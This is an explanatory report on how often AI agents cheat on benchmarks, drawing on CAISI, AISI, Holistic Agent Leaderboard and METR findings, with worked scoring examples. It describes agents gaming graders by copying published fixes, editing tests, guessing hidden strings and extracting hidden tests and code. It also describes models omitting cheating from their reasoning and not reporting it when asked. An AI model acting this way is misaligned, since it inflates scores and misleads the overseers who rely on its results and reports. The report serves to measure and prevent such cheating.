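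| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the target without using the assigned flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are lower bounds, because the review may have missed cases. They are also percentages of all runs, including failures, so cheating accounted for a larger share of the passes. If half of the CVE-Bench runs passed, 9.6 per cent of the passes would have come from cheating.

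Rates also differ between models and tasks, which the averages don't show. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All five runs that passed the tests without a real fix were by o4-mini, so its rate was 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent across the five models. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few of the 15 tasks, which suggests that those tasks need repair.

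Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess a hidden string at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the tests but gained nothing, because the grader restores the test files before scoring. A review that counted only successful cheating would miss these attempts, some of which might work in an environment with weaker protection.

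The review covered models available in 2025, so its low rates are a poor guide to newer models. In Cursor's June 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, 63 per cent of the successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro had retrieved the published fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* also reports that blocking access to these fixes lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point but Opus 4.8 Max's by 14.1 points.

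CAISI changed its tests after the review. Its coding evaluations now run offline, while its cyber evaluations let agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. It also advises benchmark builders to publish what agents may use and which rules apply. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only from transcripts the others had posted.

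### AISI's study of five models

In July 2026, AISI reported how often agents tried to cheat in its capture-the-flag exercises. It counted any action outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not it worked. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
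|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 points either way. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. Both gaps would be less certain if most of the cheating happened on a few tasks.

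An LLM monitor identified the attempts, and AISI tested it on examples that people had already found. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It could miss more than the test suggests, because the examples people noticed may be easier to spot than the rest. If it caught 80 per cent of GPT-5.4's attempts and raised no false alarms, the real rate would be 14.1/0.8, or about 17.6 per cent. It may also catch a larger share of one model's attempts than of another's, which would affect the ranking.

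AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. They may have believed this, but a reviewer who relied on their answers would still have missed the violation.

The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable sign of cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, because it decides when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

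This seems to conflict with METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning is likely to work because the most advanced models need to reason in words to do hard tasks. The two findings may concern different kinds of behaviour. A complicated plan to deceive testers may take a lot of written reasoning, whereas an agent can look up an answer with a single command. Reviewers should therefore base a verdict on the agent's tool calls and network traffic, and treat its reasoning as additional evidence.

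AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. According to Rogero, two of the studies he compares found that more capable models cheated more, except for one developer's models in each study, and a third found that they cheated less. Testers can't assume that a new model will behave like the previous one, so they have to repeat the review for each model.

AISI says it reads the transcripts behind its published ability scores and knows of no successful cheating in them. The 14.1 per cent therefore doesn't mean GPT-5.4's published score was inflated by that amount.

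### What the logs of a public leaderboard contained

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then used a language model to review 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, which covered web research, scientific programming and the reproduction of published studies.

In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. On the web research tasks, some scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. The reviewers also found harmful actions that the score didn't reflect, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card. An agent that gives up and one that leaks a customer's card number both score zero, although the second would do far more damage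 in real use.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand, which measures how many of the flags were correct. To estimate how many violations the review missed, they would also have needed to check a sample of the unflagged runs.

Kapoor and colleagues' most serious discovery was that one harness for τ-bench gave the agent example conversations to learn from that included actual tasks from the benchmark. Any model running in that harness could see test material without looking for it. They noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the harness from their results.

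A reviewer needs to distinguish this kind of leak from cheating by the model. If the harness supplied the answer, counting the run as a violation would blame the model for the harness developer's mistake. Every run with that harness is then suspect, even if the agent's actions look normal. The reviewer should therefore check the harness's instructions, examples and files before looking at what the agent did. This matters most on public leaderboards where each team submits its own harness, since a leak in one harness raises only that team's score.

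Harnesses can also cause apparent violations. One benchmark required agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents then explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. An agent can't obey both instructions, so a reviewer should record this kind of conflict as a fault in the test.

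### Three scores from the same 100 runs

After the review, the tester has to decide how to score the runs in which the agent broke the rules. Suppose 60 of 100 runs pass, and the agent broke the rules in 15 of those 60.

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Calculation | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 60/100 | 60% | How often the agent satisfies the grader by any route |
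| Count as failures | 45/100 | 45% | How often the agent completes the task within the rules |
| Drop | 45/85 | 53% | How often it succeeds in the runs that remain |

A hotel choosing an agent should use the 45 per cent score, because it doesn't want bookings changed by forbidden means. The builder can use the 60 per cent score to see how much the environment lets through. The 15-point difference is the part of the score that depends on rule-breaking.

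None of the three directly measures how often the agent could have succeeded if the forbidden routes had been closed. Let x be the share of the 15 tasks that it would then have passed. If the other runs stayed the same, its score would be

(45 + 15x)/100

Counting the runs as failures assumes that x is 0, and counting them as passes assumes that it is 1. Dropping them assumes that x is 45/85 (53 per cent), the success rate on the other runs. But agents may break rules mostly when they are stuck, so x may be lower than that, and a score of 53 per cent may be too high.

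The tester must also decide what to do with failed runs that broke the rules. Suppose 10 of the 40 failures did. Dropping all 25 rule-breaking runs gives a success rate of 45/75, or 60 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when the tester drops only the 15 rule-breaking passes. A tester who wants the success rate of rule-abiding runs has to drop both kinds. The 10 rule-breaking failures also make the agent's ability more uncertain, because it might have passed some of those tasks using a permitted method.

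The best way to estimate x is to close the forbidden routes and run the tasks again. Jain reports that Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro before Cursor closed these routes and 73.0 per cent afterwards. Counting the 63 per cent of successes that used a published fix as failures would have reduced the first score to about 32 per cent. The rerun score implies that the agent could solve about three quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the answer.

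The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent passed 55 of its 100 runs but broke the rules in 2 of those passes. The first agent leads by 60 to 55 if rule-breaking runs count as passes, but the second leads by 53 to 45 if they count as failures. If the tester drops them, the scores are 53 and 54 per cent, a difference too small to rank the agents with 100 runs each.

CAISI suggests discarding runs with violations when violations are rare, and having an LLM judge mark those runs as failures when violations are common. The choice makes little difference when violations are rare. If only 1 of the 60 passes had broken the rules, the three scores would lie between 59 and 60 per cent. Counting violations as failures prevents an agent from gaining by ignoring the rules, but it makes the judge part of the grader, so the judge's mistakes change the score. If the judge wrongly flags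 3 of the 45 legitimate passes, the agent scores 42 per cent instead of 45. The tester should therefore measure the judge's errors, as for any other LLM judge.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

For one recent model, the three treatments gave very different results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, on which an agent would succeed half the time. METR estimates it from the agent's results on software tasks of many lengths.

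In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

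| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. Cheating affects a time horizon more than an ordinary pass rate because the time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test take people 16 hours or more. If an agent appears to pass most of these five, the estimate extends far beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

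Cheating is also common on such tasks. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites an earlier METR finding that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Dropping these runs therefore removes the results that matter most to the estimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping them left several of the informative long tasks with no data, so the interval for the third estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

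METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

A reader who saw only one of these figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Claude Mythos Preview had an earlier estimate of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol would look weaker at 11.3 hours and far stronger at 270. Together, the three figures show that the test can't settle which model is better. METR has since published newer measurements. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

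Testers should publish all three scores for any evaluation in which violations could change the conclusion. They should also publish the rubric, the number of transcripts people read and the estimate of missed violations, because a tester who finds no cheating may not have looked hard. The report should include the instructions given to the model, since a different prompt could change all three scores. Jain found that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

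Publishing the transcripts lets others repeat the review when someone discovers a new exploit. Because SWE-bench had kept logs of leaderboard submissions, outsiders could check how the answers in the project histories had affected earlier scores. If a test has to stay private, the tester can release transcripts for only a representative sample of tasks.
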